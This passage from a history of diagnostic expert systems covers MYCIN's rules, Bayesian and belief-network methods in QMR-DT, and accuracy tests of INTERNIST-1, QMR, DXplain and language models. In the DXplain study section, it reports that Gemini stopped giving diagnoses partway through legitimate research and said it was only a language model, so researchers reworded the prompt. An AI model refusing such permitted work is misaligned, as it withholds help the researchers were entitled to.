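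Miller suspected that sales eventually faltered because commercial customers did not get enough of this training. His explanation is plausible because doctors who had volunteered for several tutorial sessions still needed individual help. But he called it a hypothesis and offered no sales figures or survey of former users. Doctors may also have met too few baffling cases to stay practiced with the program, or found that the answers were not worth the effort of entering the findings. By 2010, QMR was no longer on sale.

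## If-then rules and probability as alternatives

While the Pittsburgh group compiled disease profiles, other researchers wrote medical knowledge as if-then rules or as probabilities. Rules could hold advice that did not fit in a profile, and probability gave every number a definite meaning. Both methods did well in narrow fields but were hard to extend to all of internal medicine.

### How MYCIN reasoned

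MYCIN, the Stanford program that gave advice on bacterial infections, had about 400 rules by 1980. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) discusses one of them, which is roughly: if a patient is over 17 and is an alcoholic, the bacterium Diplococcus may be causing the infection.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To find out which organisms the treatment had to cover, for example, it looked up the rules whose "then" part named an organism, including the rule about alcoholism. Applying that rule required the patient's age and drinking history, so finding each of these became a smaller goal. If another rule could establish the fact, MYCIN checked that rule's conditions in the same way. Otherwise, it prompted the user for the fact. INTERNIST-1 worked in the opposite direction, from the findings to the diseases that might explain them.

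The order of the conditions in a rule affected the consultation. Because the rule about alcoholism checked age first, MYCIN never asked whether a child was an alcoholic. Clancey pointed out that only the drinking is causally connected with Diplococcus, and that the age condition is there to prevent a silly question. The rule did not mark this difference. INTERNIST-1 stored facts of this kind separately, as properties.

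Each rule carried a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how much the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. When two rules favoured the same conclusion, with certainty factors a and b, MYCIN combined them with this formula:

Combined certainty = a + b(1 − a)

Two rules with factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below complete certainty, and the second closes half of it. A third rule with a factor of 0.5 would close half of what remained and bring the total to 0.9. The order of the rules makes no difference. The total can never exceed 1, whereas INTERNIST-1's points had no upper limit.

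MYCIN also differed from INTERNIST-1 in how it reached a conclusion. Schwartz and colleagues explained in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that a rule-based system accepts a conclusion when its score passes a fixed threshold, whereas INTERNIST-1 required a lead over the nearest competitor. Szolovits and Pauker wrote in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* that MYCIN could do without comparing rivals because leaving a serious infection untreated is usually far more dangerous than the treatment. MYCIN therefore proposed treatment for every strongly suspected infection, without having to determine whether two suspected infections were alternatives or were both present.

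### Why rules suited a narrow field

MYCIN searched exhaustively, trying every relevant rule at each stage as it moved from infection to meningitis, then to bacterial meningitis and finally to the organism. Clancey considered this sufficient for the small set of diseases MYCIN covered but unrealistic for diagnosis in general. Within each stage, the program went through the possibilities in the order programmers had entered the rules. In one consultation it asked in quick succession about brain surgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, infections caught in hospital, ear infections, removal of the spleen and burns. A doctor would have grouped these questions by the organism they were meant to test for.

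Clancey discovered how much the rules left out when he used them for teaching. His program GUIDON discussed cases with medical students and checked their answers against MYCIN's rules. In one session, a student suggested the meningitis bacterium Neisseria and gave the patient's age, 34, as a reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for Neisseria, although one of the rules linked that organism with patients between 15 and 55. MYCIN could not apply that rule yet because it had not established that the patient had bacterial meningitis. The student had jumped to a plausible hypothesis from a few facts, as experienced doctors do. MYCIN had no equivalent of that step, whereas INTERNIST-1 was built around it, since every finding called up diseases at once.

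Rule sets also became harder to extend as they grew. Schwartz and colleagues had complained that new rules disturbed old ones, and the number of possible interactions shows why an author would struggle to prevent this. MYCIN's 400 rules form 79,800 pairs. INTERNIST-1's knowledge base held about 40,000 pairings of a disease with a finding, and if each became a rule, there would be about 800 million pairs of rules. Most of them would never interact, but the author could not be sure which ones would. INTERNIST-1 largely avoided this problem because its associations all had the same form and were combined only when the program added up the points. Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) made a similar objection to rules for choosing treatments in internal medicine in *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model*, a paper first presented around 1990. They thought an expert would find it extremely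 difficult to write a large set of rules that did not contradict one another.

Rules worked well in fields with clear boundaries. Because MYCIN kept its medical rules separate from the code that applied them, the Stanford group could replace the medical rules with others, such as rules for analysing the structure of buildings. Schwartz and colleagues listed commercial successes in diagnosing telephone faults, planning maintenance at power stations and configuring computers. In medicine they could name only a few limited uses, such as interpreting tests of lung function. They observed that a telephone company can tolerate a missed fault more easily than a doctor can tolerate a wrong diagnosis in a very sick patient.

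Clancey's remedy was a new program, NEOMYCIN, which added diseases that doctors might confuse with meningitis and stored the strategy of diagnosis separately from the medical facts. It could form hypotheses early, group competing diseases and ask questions to distinguish between them. INTERNIST-1 already had versions of all these features, so in this respect the rule-based work moved closer to its design.

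### Bayes' theorem and acute abdominal pain

F. T. de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, applied probability to a narrower problem in the early 1970s. His program chose among about seven common causes of sudden abdominal pain. It used Bayes' theorem, which can be written as follows for a disease D and findings f₁, f₂ and so on:

P(D | findings) = P(D) × P(f₁ | D) × P(f₂ | D) × … ÷ the sum of the same product for every disease on the list

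P(D) is the share of patients with the disease before anyone considers the findings. P(f₁ | D) is the probability of the first finding in a patient who has the disease. The table uses invented figures to apply the formula to a patient with two findings: pain in the right lower abdomen and "rebound" tenderness, which is pain when the doctor suddenly releases pressure.

| Cause | Share of patients | Right lower pain | Rebound tenderness | Product | Probability |
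|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.1680 | 82% |
| Pain that settles without a specific diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.0360 | 18% |
| Inflamed gallbladder | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.0015 | 1% |

Appendicitis starts out half as likely as the pain that settles by itself, but the two findings make it more than four times as likely. (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.)

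The final division assumes that the patient has exactly one disease on the list, which is reasonable for most people who arrive at a hospital with sudden abdominal pain.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the findings are independent among patients with the same disease, meaning that having one finding makes another neither more nor less likely. Suppose the doctor also records that the abdominal muscles are tense, and that in these patients tense muscles and rebound tenderness always occur together. The tense muscles then add no information, but the program would still multiply by their probabilities and raise the probability of appendicitis from 82 to 95 per cent. INTERNIST-1 had the same fault when it added points for related findings.

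A program could avoid assuming independence by storing the probability of every combination of findings. But with 20 yes-no findings, that would require more than a million probabilities for each disease. Szolovits and Pauker recalled that they and others had considered Bayesian methods impractical in the 1970s because assuming independence everywhere was plainly wrong and the alternative needed far more numbers than anyone could estimate.

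The main causes of abdominal pain are also common, so de Dombal's group could count findings in the records of past patients. The builders of INTERNIST-1 had to describe some diseases that few hospitals see in a year. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Adams identified a lack of adequate data as the main practical limit on using Bayes' theorem in medicine. In 1982, Miller and colleagues cited de Dombal's work as a success but added that nobody had managed to adapt a program built for a limited field to general use.

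### Turning INTERNIST-1's numbers into probabilities

In the second half of the 1980s, a group based mainly at Stanford tried to build a probabilistic program with the same range as INTERNIST-1. The group built on work from 1986 in which Heckerman and Miller showed that the frequencies in the profiles corresponded fairly well to probabilities. The program was called QMR-DT, short for "Quick Medical Reference, Decision Theoretic". Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) described its design in *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*.

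QMR-DT was a belief network, a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain facts that influence one another and each arrow has a probability. It had 534 diseases in an upper layer and 4,040 findings in a lower one. An arrow ran from each disease to every finding in its profile, for a total of 40,740 arrows. The other pairs of diseases and findings, more than two million of them, needed no probability.

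The network needed three kinds of probability. The first was the chance that a disease produces a finding, which the group derived from the frequencies. For each frequency value from 1 to 5, they asked Miller for a range of probabilities and took the midpoint.

The second was a background rate for each finding, which the group called a "leak". It covered false test results and causes outside the network. The group derived these rates from the imports. Blackford Middleton, a physician in the group, judged how often a significant disease was responsible for each of 44 findings, and the group fitted a straight line to his answers.

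| Value | Frequency: chance that the disease produces the finding | Import: chance that a significant disease is responsible for the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 39% |
| 2 | 20% | 52% |
| 3 | 50% | 65% |
| 4 | 80% | 79% |
| 5 | 98.5% | 92% |

If the diseases in the network cause a finding in 1 per cent of patients and its import is 5, those patients make up 92 per cent of everyone with the finding, and the background rate is about 0.09 per cent. With an import of 1, they make up only 39 per cent, and the background rate is about 1.6 per cent. An important finding is therefore hard to dismiss as background. INTERNIST-1 achieved roughly the same effect by taking points away for unexplained findings. The fit to Middleton's judgements was loose, with import accounting for only 41 per cent of their variation.

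The third kind of probability was how common each disease is. Shwe and colleagues estimated it from American statistics on about 192,000 patients discharged from hospital in 1984. Only about 60 per cent of the disease names closely matched the official categories, so they adjusted some figures by clinical judgement. The estimates ranged from 2 per cent for asthma, angina and diabetes to 0.002 per cent for a rare hormonal disorder.

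QMR-DT did not use evoking strengths. It could calculate which disease a finding suggests from how common each disease is and how often that disease produces the finding.

### Several causes of one finding

Unlike de Dombal's program, QMR-DT allowed a patient to have any number of diseases. It therefore needed the probability of a finding for every possible combination of its causes. With ten possible causes there are 1,024 combinations, and for most of them nobody has data. The group used a formula called the noisy-OR, which needs only one number for each cause:

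P(finding) = 1 − (1 − background rate) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the strengths of the causes present, meaning the chance that each would produce the finding alone. The formula assumes that the causes act separately, so the finding is absent only if none of them produces it. Suppose a patient has two diseases that produce a finding with strengths of 0.5 and 0.2, and the background rate is 0.01. The chance that neither the diseases nor any background cause produces the finding is 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.396, so the finding is 60.4 per cent likely.

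Without the background rate, the two strengths combine to 0.6, which is also what MYCIN's formula gives for certainty factors of 0.5 and 0.2. The arithmetic is the same, but MYCIN combined several pieces of evidence for one conclusion, while the noisy-OR combines several causes of one finding.

The formula also corrected a fault in how INTERNIST-1 divided findings among diseases. Suppose the second disease, with a strength of 0.2, affects 2 per cent of patients. If a patient has the finding and doctors have excluded the first disease, the probability of the second rises to about 30 per cent. If the patient is known to have the first disease, the probability rises only to 2.4 per cent, because the finding already has a good explanation. Henrion called this effect "explaining away". In INTERNIST-1's cruder version, a diagnosis removed a finding completely, whereas in QMR-DT the finding kept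 some of its value as evidence for a second disease, depending on how strongly the first explained it.

Many of INTERNIST-1's other simplifications remained. Shwe and colleagues acknowledged that the network still counted related findings separately, such as the muscle weakness and constipation that high blood calcium can cause. It also treated risk factors as results of a disease, with an arrow from heart attack to smoking. They left out links between diseases, although a narrowed heart valve, for example, makes heart failure much more likely. They planned to add such details gradually and test which ones mattered.

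### The cost of an exact answer

If a patient may have any combination of 534 diseases, there are 2⁵³⁴ possibilities. Shwe and colleagues imagined a computer that performed 100 billion multiplications a second, more than 30 times the speed of a leading supercomputer of the time. That computer would have taken more than 10¹⁴⁴ years to go through them all.

A method called Quickscore, which Heckerman explained in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (2013), first presented in 1989, gave the same answer with much less work. It relied on a difference between absent and present findings. If a patient does not have a finding, every disease that could have caused it either is absent or has failed to produce it. These are separate facts about each disease, so the program can multiply them together one disease at a time:

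P(finding absent) = the product, over all diseases, of [P(disease absent) + P(disease present) × (1 − p)]

With 534 diseases this takes 534 short steps. A finding that is present is harder to handle, because at least one cause has succeeded but nobody knows which, and the calculation no longer splits into separate diseases. Quickscore therefore rewrote every positive finding in terms of absent ones. For two findings, the formula is:

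P(both present) = 1 − P(first absent) − P(second absent) + P(both absent)

Each term on the right is easy to calculate, but the number of terms doubles with every positive finding. Two positive findings give four terms, ten give 1,024, and 20 give more than a million. Negative findings add only a little work.

Heckerman's program usually took less than a minute to process nine positive findings on a Macintosh II. It finished within 15 minutes for only a quarter of the 400 cases in the QMR group's library. INTERNIST-1's published consultation on the woman with jaundice and fluid in the abdomen began with 50 positive findings. If nine findings took a minute, 50 would take about four million years, or about four years on a computer a million times faster.

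The group turned to approximate methods. One was a simulation that drew combinations of diseases at random and weighted each by how well it predicted the patient's findings. It estimated the probability of a disease from the share of the total weight held by combinations that included it. The simulation ran 40,000 trials for each patient, which took an average of 94 minutes on a personal computer. QMR took 5 to 20 seconds on a different machine.

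Henrion's method, TopN, searched for the most probable combinations of diseases and put limits on the error from ignoring the rest. It was practical because a combination of more than five or six diseases is almost always too improbable to matter. On 12 fairly simple cases it took 18 seconds on average, and its best estimates were close to the exact answers. The error limits it could guarantee were much wider than the actual errors, and for some patients too wide to be useful.

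### QMR-DT against QMR

Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991) compared the two programs in the second part of *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*. They took their cases from *Scientific American Medicine*, a continuing-education publication for doctors. Of the 62 cases available, they excluded 21 because the correct disease was missing from at least one of the knowledge bases and three because the patient had more than one disease. They used another 15 while developing QMR-DT and kept the remaining 23 for the test. These patients had an average of 18 positive and 20 negative findings, the kind a doctor would have after an initial examination.

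The table shows how often each method ranked the correct disease near the top of its list. The last column gives results for a simpler version of QMR-DT that, like de Dombal's program, assumed each patient had only one disease.

| Position of the correct disease | QMR | QMR-DT | QMR-DT assuming one disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 13 of 23 |
| Top 5 | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| Top 10 | 21 | 20 | 22 |
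| Top 20 | 22 | 20 | 23 |

The difference in accuracy between QMR and QMR-DT was not statistically significant, and Middleton and colleagues described the two as comparable. With 23 cases, though, the test could easily have missed a real advantage for either program. QMR-DT's failures were also more serious. It ranked a thyroid cancer 57th, while QMR ranked it second. Both programs missed a case of coeliac disease but ranked malabsorption, the general condition it had caused, first.

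The conditions did not clearly favour either program. QMR had a newer knowledge base with a richer vocabulary, while QMR-DT sometimes had to use the nearest available term. But QMR's designers intended doctors to use it interactively, and in this comparison it scored each case only once.

The simplest method did at least as well as the full network, and took about three seconds per case. This is not surprising, because every patient in the test had one disease, as the simple method assumed. The network had been built mainly to allow for several diseases at once, and the test therefore could not show whether doing that was worth the extra computing. Middleton and colleagues also tried the simulation on harder cases from clinicopathological conferences, where patients often have several diseases. In many of these cases, two runs on the same patient gave noticeably different probabilities. A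 modified simulation later gave consistent results on complex cases, but this did not show that the diagnoses were right.

The group also changed parts of the model to see which numbers mattered. When it treated all diseases as equally common, the correct disease still came first in 10 of the 23 cases, and the change in ranking was not significant. When it gave every finding the same very low background rate, the results became significantly worse. In one case, the correct diagnosis, spasm of the gullet, fell from 4th place to 445th. This suggests that the imports were useful, whereas Sherman had found that giving all findings the same import made little difference. But Middleton and colleagues chose a uniform rate about a twentieth of the original model's median, so each unexplained finding counted heavily against a diagnosis. A uniform rate closer to the median might have worsened the results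 less.

### Did INTERNIST-1 add up the wrong quantity?

Two members of the QMR-DT group, Horvitz and Heckerman, argued in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), first presented in the mid-1980s, that INTERNIST-1's scores confused degrees of belief with changes in belief. A degree of belief is how probable a disease is given what the doctor now knows, and a change in belief is how far a new finding should move that probability. Doctors assigned evoking strengths as degrees of belief, but the program added them together as if they were changes.

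The likelihood ratio of a finding is how many times more often it occurs in people with a disease than in people without it. Multiplying the odds of the disease by this ratio gives the new odds. If the findings are independent, their evidence can therefore be added up by adding the logarithms of their ratios. Charles Peirce, the philosopher from whom Pople borrowed the term "abduction", proposed this logarithmic measure in 1878 and called it the weight of evidence.

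The published point scale makes it possible to test the charge. Suppose a common disease affects 100 people in a town and a rare one affects 10, and that three independent findings each occur in half of both groups and in nobody else, so none of them helps distinguish the diseases. Of the 55 people with a given finding, 50 have the common disease, so by the printed definitions the finding's evoking strength would be 4 for the common disease and 1 for the rare one. Each finding would then add 40 points to the common disease's score and 4 to the rare one's. In a patient with all three findings, the common disease would lead by 108 points, enough for a diagnosis, although the odds in its favour would still be ten to one, the same as before the examination.

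Now suppose the patient also has a fourth finding, which occurs in 8 of the 10 people with the rare disease and 8 of the 100 with the common one. The odds should fall to one to one. But people with this finding are split evenly between the two diseases, so its evoking strength is the same for both and the lead stays at 108 points. INTERNIST-1 would diagnose the common disease even though the two were equally likely. The charge is therefore correct, because evoking strengths include how common a disease is, and the program counted this again with every finding, which disadvantaged patients with rare diseases. This is a serious fault in a program that Myers wanted partly because doctors overlook rare diseases.

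Horvitz and Heckerman found a related error in MYCIN's certainty factors, which its designers had defined as changes in belief. For evidence in favour of a conclusion, the factor was the rise in probability divided by the largest possible rise. They considered a disease with a probability of 1 per cent and a finding 99 times as common in people who have it as in people who do not. The finding raises the probability to 50 per cent, for a certainty factor of about 0.5. A second, independent finding of the same strength should raise it to 99 per cent, for a factor of 0.98. MYCIN attached a fixed number to each rule, so it would use 0.5 both times and reach a combined factor of only 0.75.

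In 1982, before this criticism appeared, the builders of INTERNIST-1 defended the numbers as shorthand for clinical judgement where published data were lacking. They never claimed that evoking strengths were exact probabilities. This is a good answer to the objection that the numbers were imprecise, but not to Horvitz and Heckerman's objection, which would apply even if every evoking strength were perfectly accurate. The same doctors could instead have judged how much more often a finding occurs in one disease than in others, though that is a less natural question than what a finding brings to mind.

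Later work supports the builders on imprecision. In *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, a study from the 1990s, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) tested how much accuracy a network loses when its probabilities are wrong. They took three small networks of liver and bile diseases from a knowledge base related to INTERNIST-1's and altered the probabilities at random. At the lowest of three levels of noise, a probability of 80 per cent would fall below 29 or rise above 98 per cent about a third of the time. Even so, the average probability that the networks assigned to the correct answer fell only modestly.

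However, random errors partly cancel out, whereas evoking strengths erred consistently in favour of common diseases. Henrion and colleagues also generated their test patients from the original network, so their study shows how well a network withstands altered numbers but not whether its structure matches real patients. The study justifies using a rough scale from 1 to 5, but not the way INTERNIST-1 added the values.

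The error's effect in practice is less certain. Heckerman had suggested in 1989 that QMR-DT might perform significantly better than QMR, but the test on 23 cases did not support this. One reason may be that 18 positive and 20 negative findings usually provide enough evidence to outweigh a mistake about how common the diseases are. Treating all diseases as equally common had little effect on QMR-DT in the same cases. The error would matter more for a patient with a rare disease and few specific findings.

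Probabilities also let a program weigh how likely a disease is against the harms of treating and of not treating it, an advantage that did not depend on ranking diseases better. Heckerman and Horvitz gave the example of a patient with a 1 per cent chance of syphilis. A program that considered only likelihood would probably not mention syphilis, but the doctor should consider it because penicillin has few side effects and untreated syphilis is severe. A program cannot make this comparison with a score of 15 points, because the score has no fixed relation to how often the diagnosis is correct. Heckerman and Horvitz proposed extending QMR-DT to calculate, for each disease and treatment, the lowest probability at which the treatment would be worthwhile. They had not yet shown that the extended program would run fast enough or give good advice.

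## How diagnostic accuracy was tested on difficult cases

The Pittsburgh group had improved INTERNIST-1 by studying hundreds of cases, so a fair test required cases the group had not used to develop the program.

### The 1982 test

Miller and colleagues took their test cases from the 1969 clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They chose 1969 because nobody had yet entered a case from that year. Members of the project read the final diagnoses of the first 42 cases and rejected every case with a major diagnosis that had no profile. The remaining 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses.

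The group had expected to exclude more than half of the cases because the knowledge base covered at most 75 per cent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a typical patient had three of them, the chance that it covered all three was 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42 per cent. In fact, 45 per cent of the cases qualified.

The group entered only the findings that the expert discussing the case had known, which left out the pathologist's results. It did not change the knowledge base during the test. It then compared the program's diagnoses with those of the clinicians at the Massachusetts General Hospital and the experts who discussed the cases.

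A diagnosis counted as correct if the pathologists had confirmed it or everyone agreed that the patient had the syndrome. Only diagnoses central to the patient's problem counted as major. The group set aside diseases that mattered less to the illness, that the published case described only in part, or that doctors had already treated successfully.

A diagnosis counted as correct if it was definitive, stating outright that the patient had the disease, or tentative, with the correct disease at the top of an unresolved list. If the correct disease came second on the list, the answer was wrong. The group counted missed diagnoses and wrong ones separately, so naming liver cancer in a patient with pancreatitis could produce two errors.

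| Result | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| **Total correct, out of 43** | **25** | **28** | **35** |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong, definitive | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total wrong diagnoses** | **11** | **13** | **13** |

INTERNIST-1 found 58 per cent of the diagnoses, the clinicians 65 per cent and the discussants 81 per cent. The clinicians found only three more diagnoses than the program, too few to rank one above the other with any confidence. The discussants found ten more than the program, which is stronger evidence of a real difference.

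The discussants did better mainly because they named more diseases. Of all the diagnoses INTERNIST-1 put forward, 69 per cent were correct, compared with 68 per cent for the clinicians and 73 per cent for the discussants. But the program made only 22 definitive diagnoses, right or wrong, while the discussants made 40.

Doctors also had trouble with many of the diagnoses that INTERNIST-1 got wrong. Of the 18 diagnoses the program missed, the clinicians, the discussant or both also missed 11. In four of the five situations in which it reached a wrong definitive diagnosis, the discussants were wrong too. In seven instances, the program made a correct diagnosis that the clinicians or the discussant had missed.

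### Why its builders still judged it unfit for use

Miller and colleagues thought the program had performed "remarkably well" for such simple methods, but they did not consider it reliable enough to use on patients. It had missed 18 major diagnoses, often because of its design, and it could not explain its conclusions. They wanted a prospective trial, following new patients as they arrived, to compare the program with clinicians on accuracy, cost and danger to the patient.

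They also held that nobody should use CPCs to approve a program for clinical use, whatever its score. The great advantage of these cases is that a biopsy, autopsy or laboratory test has established each diagnosis, which gives testers a reference standard, an independent answer against which to mark the program. Miller (2002) later defended the cases on this ground against George Hripcsak and Adam Wilcox, who had argued that accurate reference standards rarely exist, since a program would be unnecessary if the right answer were easy to get. Miller agreed that such standards were hard to find but thought evaluators should look for one first.

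In other respects the test was less like medical practice, most obviously because it used only cases that the knowledge base covered. Miller and colleagues chose these cases with good reason, since a disease without a profile would not have tested the program's reasoning. They reported that the excluded diagnoses were no rarer or more complex than the others. But a doctor with a new patient cannot know whether the disease has a profile. If the program covered 70 to 75 per cent of all major diagnoses in similar cases and found 58 per cent of those it covered, it would have found only about 41 to 44 per cent of the total.

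CPCs are also unusually hard cases, which the journal prints because they are instructive. Their difficulty probably lowered everyone's scores, and the results don't show how the program would have done with ordinary patients. A program that does well on hard cases might still suggest too many rare diseases for a patient with a common one.

In these cases, INTERNIST-1 started with evidence that doctors had already gathered by following their own suspicions. In Case 30-1969, the woman with jaundice and fluid in the abdomen, the user could enter the protein content of that fluid, a scan of her liver and the ammonia level in her blood. The program's questions also often had no answer, because a printed case cannot supply results that the doctors never obtained. These cases were therefore a much better test of how INTERNIST-1 weighed findings than of how it would have guided an investigation.

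The people who built the program also ran the test. They knew its vocabulary well and had read the final diagnoses before anyone entered the cases. Someone who knows the answer may unintentionally choose a slightly more helpful term. The program also had an advantage because its profiles drew partly on medical literature from the decade after 1969, when the doctors had made their diagnoses. The doctors, or at least the clinicians among them, had the advantage of having seen the patients.

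Octo Barnett, who directed the Laboratory of Computer Science at the Massachusetts General Hospital, wrote the editorial that accompanied the paper. Ash and Sittig (2015), in *From "farm boy" to director of the laboratory of computer science*, trace his interest in shared computers for medical care back to the 1950s. Barnett suggested that the most exciting test of INTERNIST-1 would be to show that a person and a computer could work together productively. The 1982 test could not show this, because the program and the doctors had worked separately. The seven instances in which the program succeeded and doctors failed were a reason to test them together, though a doctor might not have recognised the program's answer as correct.

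### Four programs on 105 cases

By the early 1990s doctors could buy several diagnostic programs, but few people had tested them. Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, compared four that covered internal medicine:

- **DXplain** came from Barnett's laboratory in the 1980s. Like INTERNIST-1, it compared a patient's findings with disease profiles and ranked the diseases that might explain them. A user could select any disease on the list to see which findings supported it.
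- **Iliad**, from the University of Utah, relied mainly on Bayes' theorem. It grouped closely related findings into clusters to avoid counting one disturbance several times, a fault of INTERNIST-1.
- **Meditel** was another probabilistic program for small computers. Its developers had tested it on CPCs and also on consecutive hospital admissions with undiagnosed illnesses, according to *Computer-Assisted Adult Medical Diagnosis*. Taking every such patient in turn prevents testers from choosing cases that suit the program.
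- **QMR** was the Pittsburgh group's successor to INTERNIST-1.

Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The testers entered each case into all four programs, using the vocabulary that each developer supplied. Every program produced a ranked list of diagnoses, and the experts drew up their own lists. This test was larger and more independent than the one in 1982, and it included cases that a program failed to cover.

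No program was best on every measure. Depending on the program, the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on the list in 52 to 71 per cent of all the cases. *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Berner, Jackson and Algina, 1996) used this measure and six others for the same cases. INTERNIST-1's score of 58 per cent in 1982 is similar, but that test was harder because the correct diagnosis had to be at the top of the list.

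On average, the experts considered only 19 to 37 per cent of a program's suggestions relevant. In a list of 20 diseases, that would be four to seven, distinguished from the rest only by their rank. The programs also suggested, on average, fewer than half of the diagnoses on the experts' own lists.

However, each program proposed about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant. Myers had originally aimed to provide such reminders, and here specialists received them. The relevant suggestions were not necessarily correct, and the experts could recognise them only because they knew enough to discard the rest. Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs were suitable for physicians who could pick out the useful information and ignore the irrelevant.

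### Miller's reply

Jerome Kassirer, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gave computer-assisted diagnosis a grade of C in an editorial in the same issue. Miller objected to treating one study as conclusive. In *Evaluating Evaluations of Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1996), he argued that evaluation should be planned and continuing, because both the software and accepted medical practice change quickly. He said a test should suit the program's stage of development and examine the particular function doctors intend to use, since one program may do several jobs.

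This objection applies especially to QMR. Its designers had given up the idea that a doctor would enter a whole case and wait for an answer, but the 1994 study tested the list QMR produced from a whole case. A doctor might instead use QMR to look up what else causes a certain sign, or to check a diagnosis they already suspect. The proportion of correct diagnoses on a list does not measure how well QMR does either task.

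In his history of the project, Miller borrowed the biological terms "in vitro" and "in vivo" to classify evaluations. An in vitro test, such as the 1982 test, uses artificial cases or an artificial setting. He thought this appropriate for a new program because it puts no patient at risk. But only an in vivo test, in which clinicians use the program while caring for real patients, can show whether it is too awkward for a busy doctor or whether its advice is worth the time it takes.

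Miller had a stake in QMR, but his argument is sound. Accuracy still matters, because a program that cannot produce the right disease from a full set of findings will seldom help a doctor who has missed it.

### How far the choice of cases decides the score

Later studies of the same programs gave such different results that a single accuracy figure means little. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a 2016 meta-analysis, combined the published tests and found that, on average, Meditel retrieved the correct diagnosis in 81 per cent of cases, DXplain in 68 per cent, QMR in 64 per cent and Iliad in 62 per cent. But differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in Iliad's results and 87 per cent in QMR's. Meditel's lead may therefore reflect easier cases or more lenient marking.

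A newer web-based program called Isabel had the best result, 89 per cent. It did far worse in a 2019 comparison, *An open access medical knowledge base for community driven diagnostic decision support*. On 24 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Isabel listed the correct diagnosis among its first 20 suggestions in 50 per cent of cases and ranked it first in only 4 per cent. The figures for DXplain were 58 and 21 per cent. DXplain's rate for the first 20 suggestions was 47 per cent on a set of exam questions and 76 per cent on a set of mostly tropical disease cases.

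A program that scores low on hard cases may still do better than a doctor. In 2022, *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases* tested Isabel and one other program, which recognised the expert's diagnosis in roughly half of all the test cases. Two of its authors, doctors but not specialists, tried the 50 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and identified 28 per cent of the diagnoses. Two doctors are too few to represent the profession, but without any human comparison a reader cannot tell whether a low score is due to a poor program or difficult cases.

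### DXplain against two chatbots

Researchers also gave the same test to large language models, which are a different kind of program. These models learn to generate text by training on very large amounts of it, so nobody has to write disease profiles for them. They also accept cases written in ordinary prose.

Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, compared DXplain with two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5, as they stood in March 2024. By then DXplain had more than 2,680 disease profiles, about five times as many as INTERNIST-1 in 1982. The 36 test cases came from three academic medical centres, and Friedman (1999) had used them in a trial of Iliad and QMR with doctors.

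To prepare the cases for DXplain, six physicians from outside its team marked the findings in the case descriptions, with three physicians reading each case. Two researchers who did not know the diagnoses then took the findings that at least two of the three had marked and translated them into DXplain's terms. The language models received the case text itself, with a prompt to act as the discussant at a hospital conference and list at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. Halfway through, Gemini stopped giving diagnoses and replied that it was only a language model, so the researchers had to reword the prompt.

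| Correct diagnosis, out of 36 cases | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the first 25, without laboratory results | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| Among the first 25, with laboratory results | 26 | 23 | 21 |
| Among the first 5, without laboratory results | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Among the first 5, with laboratory results | 14 | 13 | 8 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, so the study shows only that DXplain, an expert system begun in the 1980s, could still perform about as well as the chatbots of early 2024, not that it was better. DXplain had an advantage because its knowledge base covered all 36 diagnoses, and the laboratory that built DXplain also conducted the study. Newer models have since replaced both chatbots.

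DXplain's failures resembled INTERNIST-1's. When a patient with a rare disease had only vague findings such as fever and chills, DXplain favored common diseases. It missed another diagnosis because the disease's profile did not include one of the patient's findings. In a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, it gave too much weight to the chest pain's three-week duration.

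The language models and DXplain tended to fail on different patients. DXplain listed the correct diagnosis for 27 of the 36 patients in at least one version of the test, and one or both language models listed it for six of the other nine, bringing the total to 33. Feldman and colleagues suggested using each kind of program to check the other, though a doctor who combined their lists would have many more wrong suggestions to read.

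GPT-4's results also depended on how people used it. Feldman and colleagues cite a report by Rutledge in which GPT-4 included the correct diagnosis in its first six suggestions for 61 per cent of the same cases. In their own test, the correct diagnosis was in the first five for 36 per cent. The extra place on the list probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The request for 25 diagnoses may have changed the order, and GPT-4 can give different answers to the same question.

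### Language models on the published conferences

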